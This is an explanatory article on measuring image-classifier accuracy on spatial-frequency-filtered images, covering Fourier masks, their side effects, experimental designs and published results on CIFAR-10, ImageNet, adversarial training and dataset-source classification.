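# Image classifier accuracy on low-pass and high-pass filtered images

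## How an image is filtered by spatial frequency

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "container ship". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled photographs. A network might tell the classes apart by coarse detail, such as broad shapes and shading, by fine detail, such as texture and sharp edges, or by both. To find out which, researchers remove one or the other and measure how many of the altered photographs the network still classifies correctly.

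In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on photographs filtered to keep only very fine detail. The network classified more than half of them correctly, although a person sees almost nothing in the same images. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the filter removed, how else it changed the image, and what images the network was trained on.

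Much of this research uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The most common version of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 fine-grained classes, including over a hundred dog breeds, and networks usually take its images at 224 by 224 pixels. The networks mostly come from the ResNet family. These are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights across the image, and they add the input of each block of layers back to its output. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the network's number of layers.

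### Spatial frequency and the spectrum

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. It is low for a clear sky and high for fur or gravel. The simplest case is a grating, a pattern of even stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. A grating with 12 light-and-dark cycles across the image has a frequency of 12 cycles per image. Stripes also have a direction, so the frequency is written as a pair of numbers $(u,v)$, where $u$ is the number of cycles across the width and $v$ is the number down the height.

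Any digital image equals a sum of gratings, and the two-dimensional Fourier transform finds them. For a grey image $X$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels it computes

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}X(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}.$$

Each coefficient $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the grating, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the stripes. The transform converts the image's $N^2$ pixels into $N^2$ coefficients, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly from them. Researchers process the red, green and blue channels of colour images separately.

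The full set of coefficients is the spectrum. Software normally puts $F(0,0)$, which is proportional to the average brightness, in a corner of the grid. Researchers shift it to the centre so that frequency increases with distance from the centre. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows that a grating of 12 cycles then appears as two bright points, one 12 steps to each side of the centre. The points come in pairs because pixel values are real numbers, so $F(-u,-v)$ has the same magnitude as $F(u,v)$ and the opposite phase.

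A sharp edge produces a bright line through the centre of the spectrum, at right angles to the edge, because a sudden step in brightness is made up of gratings of every frequency. An object's outline is therefore spread across frequency bands. A blurred image still shows roughly where the outline runs, and an image with only fine detail shows it as a thin line.

### How energy falls with frequency

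The energy at a given frequency is the squared magnitude of its coefficient. In photographs, it falls steeply as frequency rises. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, gives the average energy at frequency $f$ as $A/f^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is typically near 2. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the finding back to 1987. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also reports an exponent close to 2, based on 12,000 image patches and holding over more than a tenfold range of frequency. The distribution of energy varies between pictures. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a picture of leafless tree trunks has its energy at lower frequencies than one full of foliage.

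Simoncelli derives the law from scale invariance, the assumption that zooming in or out leaves the statistics of photographs unchanged. Zooming stretches or squeezes the frequency axis. If this only multiplies the spectrum by a constant, the spectrum must be a power law, because no other function has this property.

If the exponent is 2, the energy of each coefficient falls with the square of its distance from the centre. The number of coefficients in a thin ring around the centre grows in proportion to the ring's radius, so every doubling of frequency contains about the same total energy. The band from 8 to 16 cycles, for example, has about as much energy as the band from 4 to 8, spread over four times as many coefficients.

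The high frequencies of a photograph have little energy, but they may still reveal a good deal about its class, because the power law fixes only their magnitudes and not their phases. Simoncelli notes that scrambling the phases completely destroys the appearance of a picture. Random images with the right power law and arbitrary phases look like clouds.

### Circular masks

To filter an image, researchers transform it, multiply the spectrum by a frequency mask (a grid of ones and zeros) and apply the inverse transform. The commonest mask is a disc. With the centre of the spectrum at $(c,c)$, the disc of radius $r$ is

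$$M_r(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\sqrt{(i-c)^2+(j-c)^2}\le r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Low-pass filtering keeps the coefficients where $M_r=1$ and produces a blurred image. High-pass filtering keeps the rest, which leaves faint edges and fine texture. The two filtered images add up to the original.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 images have 1,024 coefficients per channel. The table shows what each disc keeps. Its last column excludes average brightness and assumes an image that follows the power law exactly, with an exponent of 2.

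| Radius | Coefficients kept | Share of coefficients | Approximate share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 197 | 19% | 75% |
| 12 | 441 | 43% | 88% |
| 16 | 795 | 78% | 96% |

At radius 12, the high-pass image keeps more than half of the coefficients but about an eighth of the energy. At radius 16, it keeps only the corners of the spectrum, which represent very fine patterns that vary both horizontally and vertically.

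### Other filters, and why cutoffs do not compare

Yin and colleagues used squares instead of discs. Their low-pass filter keeps a square of width $B$ centred on the lowest frequency. On CIFAR-10, a width of 15 keeps 225 coefficients and reaches 7 cycles along the axes but almost 10 along the diagonals. Their high-pass filter centres the square on the highest frequency, so it keeps only coefficients whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both high, and is not the complement of the low-pass filter. A width of 31 keeps 961 of the 1,024 coefficients but deletes every purely vertical or horizontal grating, even the finest.

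Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Blurring multiplies the amplitude of a grating of $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$, so higher frequencies fade gradually, with no sharp cutoff. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, made low-pass images this way, with standard deviations of up to 40 pixels. They made high-pass images by subtracting a blurred copy from the original, so a smaller standard deviation left less of the image. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again also acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested both blurring and resizing.

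A mask can also act on the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform but uses only cosines. The JPEG image format applies it to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lowest frequency is in the top-left corner of the resulting grid of coefficients, so a low-pass mask keeps that corner. In one block that straddled a sharp edge, Birchfield found 83.1% of the energy in the top-left 2 by 2 coefficients. Each step away from the corner adds half a cycle across the block, compared with a whole cycle in the Fourier spectrum.

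A cutoff frequency is hard to interpret without the image size, the transform and the shape of the mask. A disc of radius 12 keeps 43% of the coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image but under 1% of those of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels halves the contrast of a 16-cycle grating in an image 256 pixels wide, and of a 2-cycle grating in an image 32 pixels wide.

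Some researchers state cutoffs as fractions of the highest frequency, which only partly helps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) divides its low, middle and high bands at 25% and 80% of the maximum. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) uses 0.2 and 0.8 of the Nyquist frequency, which is the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent along an axis (16 cycles for a CIFAR-10 image). It labels the images that keep frequencies below 0.2 "high-pass", apparently by mistake. Even when cutoffs are converted correctly, there is still a choice between cycles per image and cycles per pixel. Cycles per image describe how finely the filter resolves an object that fills the frame, while cycles per pixel describe what reaches a network's first layer, whose grids of weights are only a few pixels wide. Two filters can match in one unit and differ widely in the other.

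### Side effects of filtering

A mask with a sharp cutoff leaves faint ripples beside strong edges, called ringing. Multiplying the spectrum by a mask is equivalent to replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of the image's pixels, using a fixed pattern of weights. For a sharp-edged mask, that pattern oscillates across the whole image. A Gaussian filter avoids the ripples. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, saw such artefacts in their filtered images, mostly in the background. They judged that the objects remained easy for people to recognise, but a network may respond to ripples that a person ignores.

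The Fourier transform can also create false edges at the image's borders. It treats the image as a tile that repeats forever, so the top row touches the bottom row. In a photo of bright sky above dark ground, this creates an edge that isn't in the photo, and high-pass filtering preserves it. Geirhos and colleagues blurred images without the Fourier transform and surrounded each one with uniform grey instead of repeating it.

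High-pass filtering with a disc also deletes the central coefficient, and with it the average brightness. The pixel values then average zero and many are negative, while ordinary image values run from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues shifted their high-pass images back to the average of all their test images, 0.4423, so that strong filtering produced an almost uniform grey. They then clipped values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which affected fewer than 0.001% of pixels. Without the shift, clipping would have set every negative value to 0 and put back some of the frequencies that the filter had removed, because cutting off a wave's troughs changes its spectrum.

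Rescaling matters most for the comparison between people and networks. High-pass images have so little contrast that Yin and colleagues had to amplify them for print: they subtracted the mean $\bar X$ of the pixels and divided by their standard deviation $s_X$,

$$X_{\text{norm}}=\frac{X-\bar X}{s_X}.$$

A reader of the paper therefore sees far more than the filtered image alone would show. The network's input may or may not go through a similar step. Wang, Wu and colleagues, for instance, normalised their filtered training images to the standard pixel scale. So networks in two experiments with identical masks can receive inputs of very different contrast, and low contrast alone might lower accuracy.

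If an irregular mask keeps a coefficient but deletes its partner on the opposite side of the centre, the inverse transform returns complex numbers. Researchers usually discard the imaginary part, which leaves the grating that the pair represents at half its original amplitude.

### Three experimental designs

In test-only filtering, researchers take a network trained on ordinary images and filter only the test images, as Wolff and colleagues did with blur. This shows whether the network still classifies images correctly when part of the spectrum is missing. The filtered images are off-distribution, meaning statistically unlike anything in the training set, which makes a wrong answer harder to interpret.

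In filtered training, researchers apply the same filter to the training and test images, as Yin and colleagues did for the result at the start. This tests whether the remaining band contains enough information for a network of this type to learn the classes. Because the network is new and was never trained on ordinary photographs, its accuracy is better evidence about the images than about how an ordinary network behaves.

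A crossed design trains separate networks on ordinary and filtered images and tests each network on every version. Jo and Bengio prepared three versions of CIFAR-10: unfiltered, low-pass filtered with a disc of radius 11, and with about a tenth of the coefficients removed at random. Three training sets and three test sets give nine accuracies for each network architecture. If an ordinary network does badly on low-pass images but a network trained on them does well, the images evidently still contain enough information, so the ordinary network's failure must come from a mismatch between its training and test images. Comparing the accuracies shows how much of a fall in accuracy is due to lost information and how much to that mismatch.

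### Accuracy, error rates and reliance

Accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. The baseline for comparison is random guessing, which gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Two further measures concern a single class. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of images of the class that the network assigns to it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images of all other classes that the network assigns to it. In a test with ten images from each of ten classes, a network that answers "ship" for 9 of the 10 ships and 27 of the 90 other images has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for ships. A network that always answered "ship" would have a TPR and an FPR of 100% for ships, and an accuracy of 10%.

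Reliance is the degree to which a trained network's decisions on ordinary images depend on a given feature. Suppose a network can identify zebras from stripes alone, but can also recognize a zebra by its outline when the stripes are missing from an ordinary photograph. This network relies little on stripes, even though it scores well on images that contain only stripes.

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a class in place of fuller information about the object. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found that a network still recognised container ships when only 5% of the frequencies remained. When they kept the same frequencies in pictures of other things, the network became more likely to classify those pictures as container ships. They therefore look for a high true positive rate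 (TPR) together with a high false positive rate (FPR). *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), which covers 1,000 classes, counts a class as subject to a shortcut when the TPR alone passes a threshold.

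## Ordinary networks tested on filtered images

Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images, on filtered ones. They show eight test images, including a truck, a cat, an airplane and a ship, each split at radius 12 into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. The network labels all eight originals and their high-frequency parts correctly, even though the high-frequency parts look almost black. It mislabels the low-frequency parts, which look much like the originals to a person.

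### Eight selected images

Wang and colleagues selected these examples because they show the effect. In an article about the work, Haohan Wang, the first author, said there were about 600 such images. If that count refers to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the effect appears in about 6% of them. According to the article, nothing in ordinary training discourages a network from using high frequencies, but networks have no tendency towards them.

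The paper's more general argument assumes that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, $x_l$, while a network can use both $x_l$ and the high-frequency part, $x_h$. People assign the labels, so the labels depend on $x_l$ alone. But training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns in $x_h$. Learning such patterns differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images, because a high-frequency pattern that people can't see may also predict the class in new images.

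Wang and colleagues derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness from the same assumption. Suppose a network assigns different labels to an image $x$ and its low-frequency part $x_l$. A person gives both the same label, so the network must misclassify at least one. If it classifies $x$ correctly, removing detail that a person cannot see causes it to misclassify the image.

The assumption is an idealisation, and how plausible it is depends on the filter radius. A low-pass CIFAR-10 image still looks much like the original at radius 12 but is visibly blurred at radius 4.

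The average results differ from those in the eight examples. Wang and colleagues also filtered photographs for an object detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them. With the frequencies split at radius 128, its mean average precision was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts, which hold coarse detail, and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts, which hold fine detail. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector recognised some objects better after low-pass filtering, and the researchers saw no apparent reason why.

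### What a network learns first

Wang and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 through training to find out when a network picks up coarse detail. After each epoch (one pass through the training set), they tested it on low-pass copies of the training images at each of their four radii. The network never trained on these copies. They ran the experiment once with the true labels and once with the labels shuffled at random among the images. Networks can learn shuffled labels only by memorising individual images, and this one needed 300 epochs instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy.

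With true labels, the network classified about 40% of the radius-4 images correctly after one epoch, compared with 10% for random guessing. With shuffled labels, it barely learned these images. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network with true labels learns coarse patterns first and fine ones later, whereas a network with shuffled labels learns both without favoring either. They suggest that coarse patterns predict the true labels more reliably, so learning them reduces the training error faster. Their results from networks trained on only one part of the spectrum supported this view.

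The true-label curve is good evidence that coarse patterns are useful early in training. The shuffled-label curve is harder to interpret, because a network that has memorised an exact image might fail on any altered copy, whichever frequencies are missing. The published curves cover only low-pass copies, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from a real difference in how the network uses coarse and fine detail.

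### How training methods change the result

The same tests showed that common training choices, such as batch size, alter a network's response to high-pass images. Batch size is the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights. Networks trained with large batches responded less to high frequencies and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than networks trained with small batches, but both accuracies were lower.

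Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, left ordinary accuracy about the same but led the network to pick up much more high-frequency information. Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) rescales the signals inside a network to a common average and spread during training. It increased the use of both low and high frequencies, most clearly at radii 4 and 8. Wang and colleagues conjecture that high-frequency signals are normally too faint for a network to learn easily, and that BatchNorm amplifies them. If so, BatchNorm should help less when the training images contain no high frequencies. In an experiment on low-pass training images, its benefit did shrink as the radius fell.

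Adversarial training had roughly the opposite effect. This method includes adversarial examples in the training set. These are images with a small change, often invisible to people, computed to cause an error. The training lowered ordinary accuracy and made the network largely insensitive to high-pass images at radii 12 and 16. At radius 4, however, the adversarially trained network responded to high-pass images more than the ordinary network did. These results are compatible because a radius-4 high-pass image retains almost half of a typical photograph's energy, including much of the detail that defines outlines.

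The use of high frequencies also depended on the architecture and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. ResNets used high frequencies less than three older designs did. Of five optimisers, only plain stochastic gradient descent led to heavy use of them. A result from one ResNet-18 is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

### Dividing the spectrum by energy

Researchers chose the radii in these experiments and decided which frequencies counted as high. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make the division less arbitrary. They split the spectrum into rings of equal energy, removed one ring at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. This is a milder test than a low-pass or high-pass filter because most of the spectrum remains in every image.

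They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used ten for the larger images in VGGFace2, which contains faces, and in a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. They measured distance from the centre as $|u|+|v|$, so the rings are diamond-shaped. They never deleted the central coefficient, so average brightness stayed the same.

The most important frequencies depended on the images:

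- On CIFAR-10, deleting the third or fourth of the five rings did the most damage.
- On SVHN, it was the second or third.
- On the animal photographs and the faces, low frequencies tended to matter most, although the second ring was slightly more important than the first for some face networks.

Three families of networks produced curves with similar shapes, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias. They thought "mid-frequency" described the bias they saw better, and suspected it came more from the data than from the networks.

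Dividing the spectrum into rings of equal energy rather than equal width can change which frequencies seem important, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. If the rings are equally wide, deleting an outer one hardly alters the image, and that alone may make the ring seem unimportant. Equal-energy rings avoid this problem by making the outer rings wider, but each outer ring then contains far more coefficients than an inner one. Equal energy also does not guarantee equal information about the class.

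The positions of the rings also depend on the definition of energy, which the paper takes to be the magnitude of a coefficient, not the squared magnitude. For a CIFAR-10 image that follows the power law exactly, the third and fourth rings would cover values of $|u|+|v|$ from about 3 to 11 with squared magnitudes, but from about 9 to 18 with plain magnitudes. The paper's measurements suggest that the rings were based on plain magnitudes. Deleting a ring causes a mean-squared pixel error proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes removed, so rings with equal squared magnitudes would all cause the same error, but on the animal photographs and faces the error fell quickly towards the outer rings.

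Abello and colleagues also divided each fall in accuracy by this pixel error. The ratio was highest at middle to high frequencies in all four collections. It is useful for studying attacks because it shows the frequencies at which a small change to an image reduces accuracy most. These aren't necessarily the frequencies the network uses most, because a ring can have a high ratio if it contains little energy.

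### Networks trained to resist attacks

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on Caltech-256, which has about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. They made low-pass, high-pass and randomly filtered copies of the test images, following the approach of Jo and Bengio. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so they added an "underfit" network as a control. They trained it only on ordinary images and stopped at a similarly low accuracy.

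The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly after filtering, out of those it had classified correctly before.

| Network | Low-pass | High-pass | Random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.5 | 73.5 |
| Underfit | 14.5 | 17.6 | 62.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 71.1 | 3.6 | 73.4 |

The difference on low-pass images is very large, and the underfit network shows that lower accuracy on unfiltered images does not explain it. Scoring each network on a different set of images does not explain it either. The ordinary network classified 83.3% of the unfiltered test set correctly, and the adversarially trained networks of this type classified between 66% and 79% correctly. The adversarially trained network in the table therefore classified at least 47% of all the low-pass images correctly. The ordinary network classified 13% correctly,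 again counting only images that it had classified correctly before filtering.

Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks depend more on low frequencies, and the high-pass column supports this. But the networks may also differ in how well they tolerate changes to an image. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, and low-pass filtering changes an image's energy less than high-pass filtering does. The description of the filters gives no radius, so it is hard to judge how severe either test was or to compare the results with other experiments.

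The randomly filtered images are also unlike the training images, yet the ordinary network kept almost three quarters of its correct answers on them. Being off-distribution therefore does not always ruin accuracy, and the effect depends on how the image has changed.

### Does accuracy on filtered images predict generalisation?

If a preference for some frequencies made networks better or worse, accuracy on filtered images should predict performance on other tests. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested this on 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The networks differed only in training method, so differences in architecture could not affect the comparison.

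Each network's score is its accuracy on filtered images divided by its accuracy on unfiltered ones, averaged over four cutoffs from 10% to 40%. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.63 on low-pass images and 0.01 on high-pass images. The highest low-pass score was 0.84, from a network trained on heavily altered copies of the training images. The network best at high-pass images classified only about 9% of them correctly.

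The filter is square, and a cutoff of 30% extends 30% of the way from the centre of the spectrum to its edge, so a low-pass image at that setting keeps only about 9% of the coefficients. The high-pass scale is ambiguous because a higher cutoff deletes more of the image in the published code, but according to a figure caption, the filtered images approach the original as the cutoff rises.

Other results support the caption over the code. If the code were right, the mildest high-pass test would remove only frequencies below about 11 cycles per image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* that an ordinary ImageNet network still classified 39% of images correctly after a similar cut at 10 cycles, but only 0.4% after a cut at 65. A score of 0.01 fits much better with tests that keep only the highest frequencies.

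Gavrikov and Keuper compared the networks' low-pass and high-pass scores with their accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial examples. Across all 48 networks, the low-pass score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on the first three, but it correlated positively with accuracy on adversarial examples. The high-pass score had moderate to strong positive correlations with accuracy on the first three and a negative correlation with accuracy on adversarial examples.

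The positive correlations came mostly from the difference between networks that got almost no high-pass images right and networks that got a few. Further gains in high-pass accuracy brought little improvement, and sometimes a decline. The paper suggests that a slight ability to use high frequencies helps, but adds that the networks may instead be exploiting frequency shortcuts in the datasets. It also notes that the correlation appears on many very different datasets, which are unlikely to all contain the same shortcuts.

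Dividing by ordinary accuracy also affects the ranking. A network trained without adversarial attacks had a low-pass score of 0.62 and an ordinary accuracy of 75.8%. A network trained against one of the strongest attacks had a higher score, 0.78, but an ordinary accuracy of only 56.1%. Multiplying each score by the ordinary accuracy shows that the first network classified an average of about 47% of low-pass images correctly and the second about 44%, so the second was slightly worse at classifying blurred images despite its higher score.

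Other work also finds low frequencies more useful to networks than high ones. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports that training makes the classes easier to separate at low and middle frequencies, but that the classes' features almost coincide at the highest frequencies. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) reports that better-performing networks make more use of low-frequency features. Gavrikov and Keuper found no such trend among networks of a single architecture, so differences between architectures may explain some of the disagreement.

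### Filtering adversarial images

Filtering can also show which frequencies carry an adversarial attack. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied low-pass filters of increasing width to natural images and their adversarial versions. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The datasets were CIFAR-10, the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

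As the filter let through more frequencies, accuracy on natural images rose to the network's normal level, while accuracy on adversarial images rose at first and then fell. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy peaked at around 40% and dropped to zero once the filter let through the whole image. When it let through only the lowest frequencies, these networks did about equally well on natural and adversarial images, so the lowest frequencies of the attack did little harm. For transformers, accuracy on the two kinds of image already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies.

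A low-pass image lacks part of its spectrum, which might itself confuse the network. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping frequencies between the natural and adversarial versions of an image, so that every test image had a complete spectrum. They took the frequencies inside a disc from the adversarial version and the rest from the natural one, or the other way round. The damage came mainly from the middle and high frequencies of the attack for an ordinary ResNet-18, and from the low and middle frequencies for an adversarially trained one.

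Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies could protect convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues had already tried this and found that it stopped most attacks. They did not consider it a real solution, because the filter works mainly by keeping attackers from getting the information they need to compute an attack. Attackers can also limit their changes to the frequencies the filter lets through. When Zhang and colleagues confined attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network to frequencies up to 25 cycles per image, its accuracy fell from about 73% to 5%.

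### What high and low accuracy can establish

High accuracy on filtered images shows that the remaining frequencies are enough for that network on that task. Wolff and colleagues, for example, blurred the test images for a large network trained on captioned pictures from the web. The blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which halves the contrast of a grating with about 17 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. On a benchmark of distorted images in 16 broad classes, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, so coarse detail was enough for most of these decisions. It might not be enough to tell apart a hundred breeds of dog, and the network may still use fine detail when it is available.

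Low accuracy on filtered images has several possible causes. The filter may have removed all the information that distinguishes the classes, or only the information this network depends on, leaving some that a different network could use. Or the features the network uses may still be there, but ringing, low contrast or the loss of average brightness prevents it from recognising them.

Lost information is often not the main reason ordinary networks do poorly on filtered images, since networks trained on such images do much better. When Zhang and colleagues kept only frequencies up to 25 cycles, an ordinary ImageNet network classified 29.3% of images correctly, while one trained on images filtered in the same way reached 66.5%. With only frequencies above 65 cycles, the figures were 0.4% and 65.2%, so we can infer almost nothing from the ordinary network's failure about how much information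 the high-pass images contain.

An ordinary network's internal features can retain useful information about high-pass images that a final classifier trained only on ordinary images may not use. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that falls between filtering only the test images and retraining the whole network. The test leaves the main body of a network unchanged and trains only a simple final classifier, on 16 filtered images per class. With frequencies below 32 cycles removed, DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, reached 56.1% accuracy, about two thirds of its score on unfiltered images.

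## Networks trained and tested on filtered images

Training a network on filtered images removes the mismatch between training and test images, so its accuracy depends on how well the remaining frequencies predict the class and how easily that type of network can learn from them. For example, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports 27.5% accuracy on low-pass CIFAR-10 images for a network trained on ordinary images and 89.7% for one trained on low-pass images from the start.

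### Severe filtering on ImageNet

Yin and colleagues achieved more than 50% accuracy on nearly invisible high-pass images with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They also trained networks on severely low-pass filtered photographs, which look like blobs of colour, and these still classified more than 30% correctly.

The two filters may not be equally severe, so these two figures do not show that fine detail is more useful than coarse detail. Over the whole range of cutoffs, accuracy fell much faster as Yin and colleagues removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily because these have so little energy.

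How much fine detail matters may depend on the task. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) applied low-pass and high-pass filters, at seven strengths each, to images for a fine-grained task, in which the classes are closely related. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose slightly under weak low-pass filtering and collapsed under strong low-pass filtering, but fell only gradually under high-pass filtering. The paper concludes that fine detail matters far more in fine-grained tasks than in general ones. However, it matched the two filters by the size of their kernels (the grids of weights they apply) rather than by how much of the image they removed. If it made the high-pass images by subtracting blurred copies from the originals, a larger kernel would have left more of the image, so the two filters' results would not be comparable at each kernel size.

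### Predicting a label and using a feature

Yin and colleagues think their result may help explain how ordinary networks behave. They compare it to an experiment on a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A network that learns to use the pixel does badly when the pixel is missing. Faint high-frequency patterns also help predict the label, so Yin and colleagues are not surprised that networks use them and fail when something disturbs them.

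The filtering experiment shows only the first half of this argument, that high frequencies predict the label. It does not show that a network trained on whole photographs uses them, because the high-pass networks were trained only on high frequencies. Abello and colleagues also interpret the result this narrowly.

Zhang and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks on filtered images, each using a frequency band that did not overlap with the other's, and each network classified about two thirds of the images correctly. If both were tested on the same images, they must both have been right on at least 31% of them, because the two accuracies add up to 131.7%. Either coarse or fine detail alone is enough to classify those images. An ordinary network might use either or both, and training on filtered images cannot show which. Yin and colleagues got direct evidence about ordinary networks by adding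 noise at one frequency at a time.

### Mild filters

Yin and colleagues also trained networks with much milder filters, and their high-pass results are easy to confuse with those from severe filters. The table gives accuracy on images that were filtered but not otherwise corrupted. The CIFAR-10 network is a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet. The energy shares exclude average brightness and again assume an exact power law.

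| Images | Filter | Coefficients kept | Approximate share of energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass, width 15 | 22% | 77% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | High-pass, width 31 | 94% | 69% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | Low-pass, width 45 | 4% | 69% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet | High-pass, width 223 | 99% | 80% | 75.0% |

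Deleting every purely vertical or horizontal grating along with the average brightness, as the mild high-pass filter does, is the same as subtracting from each pixel the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole image:

$$X'(x,y)=X(x,y)-\bar X_{\text{row}}(y)-\bar X_{\text{col}}(x)+\bar X.$$

A brightness gradient from sky to ground disappears, but most of the objects' shapes and shading remain. An accuracy of 75.0% on such images is therefore not evidence that a network can classify images from fine detail alone. The low-pass result on ImageNet is more informative, because a network lost only 5.4 percentage points of accuracy when 96% of the coefficients were missing.

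The filter also affects how accurately these networks classify corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, the ordinary network averaged 77.3% accuracy, the low-pass network 83.0% and the high-pass network 67.5%. The low-pass network did much better than the ordinary one on blurred images, with 89.3% against 72.7% for Gaussian blur, for example. It did worse on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies.

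The high-pass network did worse than the ordinary one on every CIFAR-10 corruption. On ImageNet, high-pass filtering raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on reduced contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on the other ten corruptions tested. The filter may have helped partly because it acts on the corrupted image and can remove some of the corruption before the image reaches the network.

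### Labels that people cannot see

Networks trained on filtered images can also learn labels other than object names. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to tell whether a picture came from YFCC, CC or DataComp, three large image collections. They trained it on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. Their filters split the spectrum of each 224 by 224 image at a radius of 40, so the low-pass images kept about 10% of the coefficients.

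| Training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 82.0% |
| High frequencies only | 79.2% |
| Low frequencies only | 70.4% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

The comparison with unfiltered images is inexact because the filtered images were grey and the unfiltered ones were in colour, and average colour alone was enough for 48.5% accuracy. Training on filtered images also left out some of the random image changes used for the unfiltered network. With a softer filter at a radius of 30, high-pass accuracy was still 5 to 11 points above low-pass accuracy in all four networks tested. A ResNet-34 reached 81.6% on both high-pass and unfiltered images.

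Zeng and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when they removed all frequencies within a radius of 150 than within a radius of 115. At a radius of 150, only about 0.6% of the coefficients remain, all near the corners of the spectrum. Images filtered at a radius of 115 keep all of those coefficients and others, so they contain at least as much information about the source, but the network must have learned less from them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the less informative frequencies obscured the informative ones. Accuracy after training on filtered images is therefore only a lower limit on how well the remaining frequencies could predict the label.

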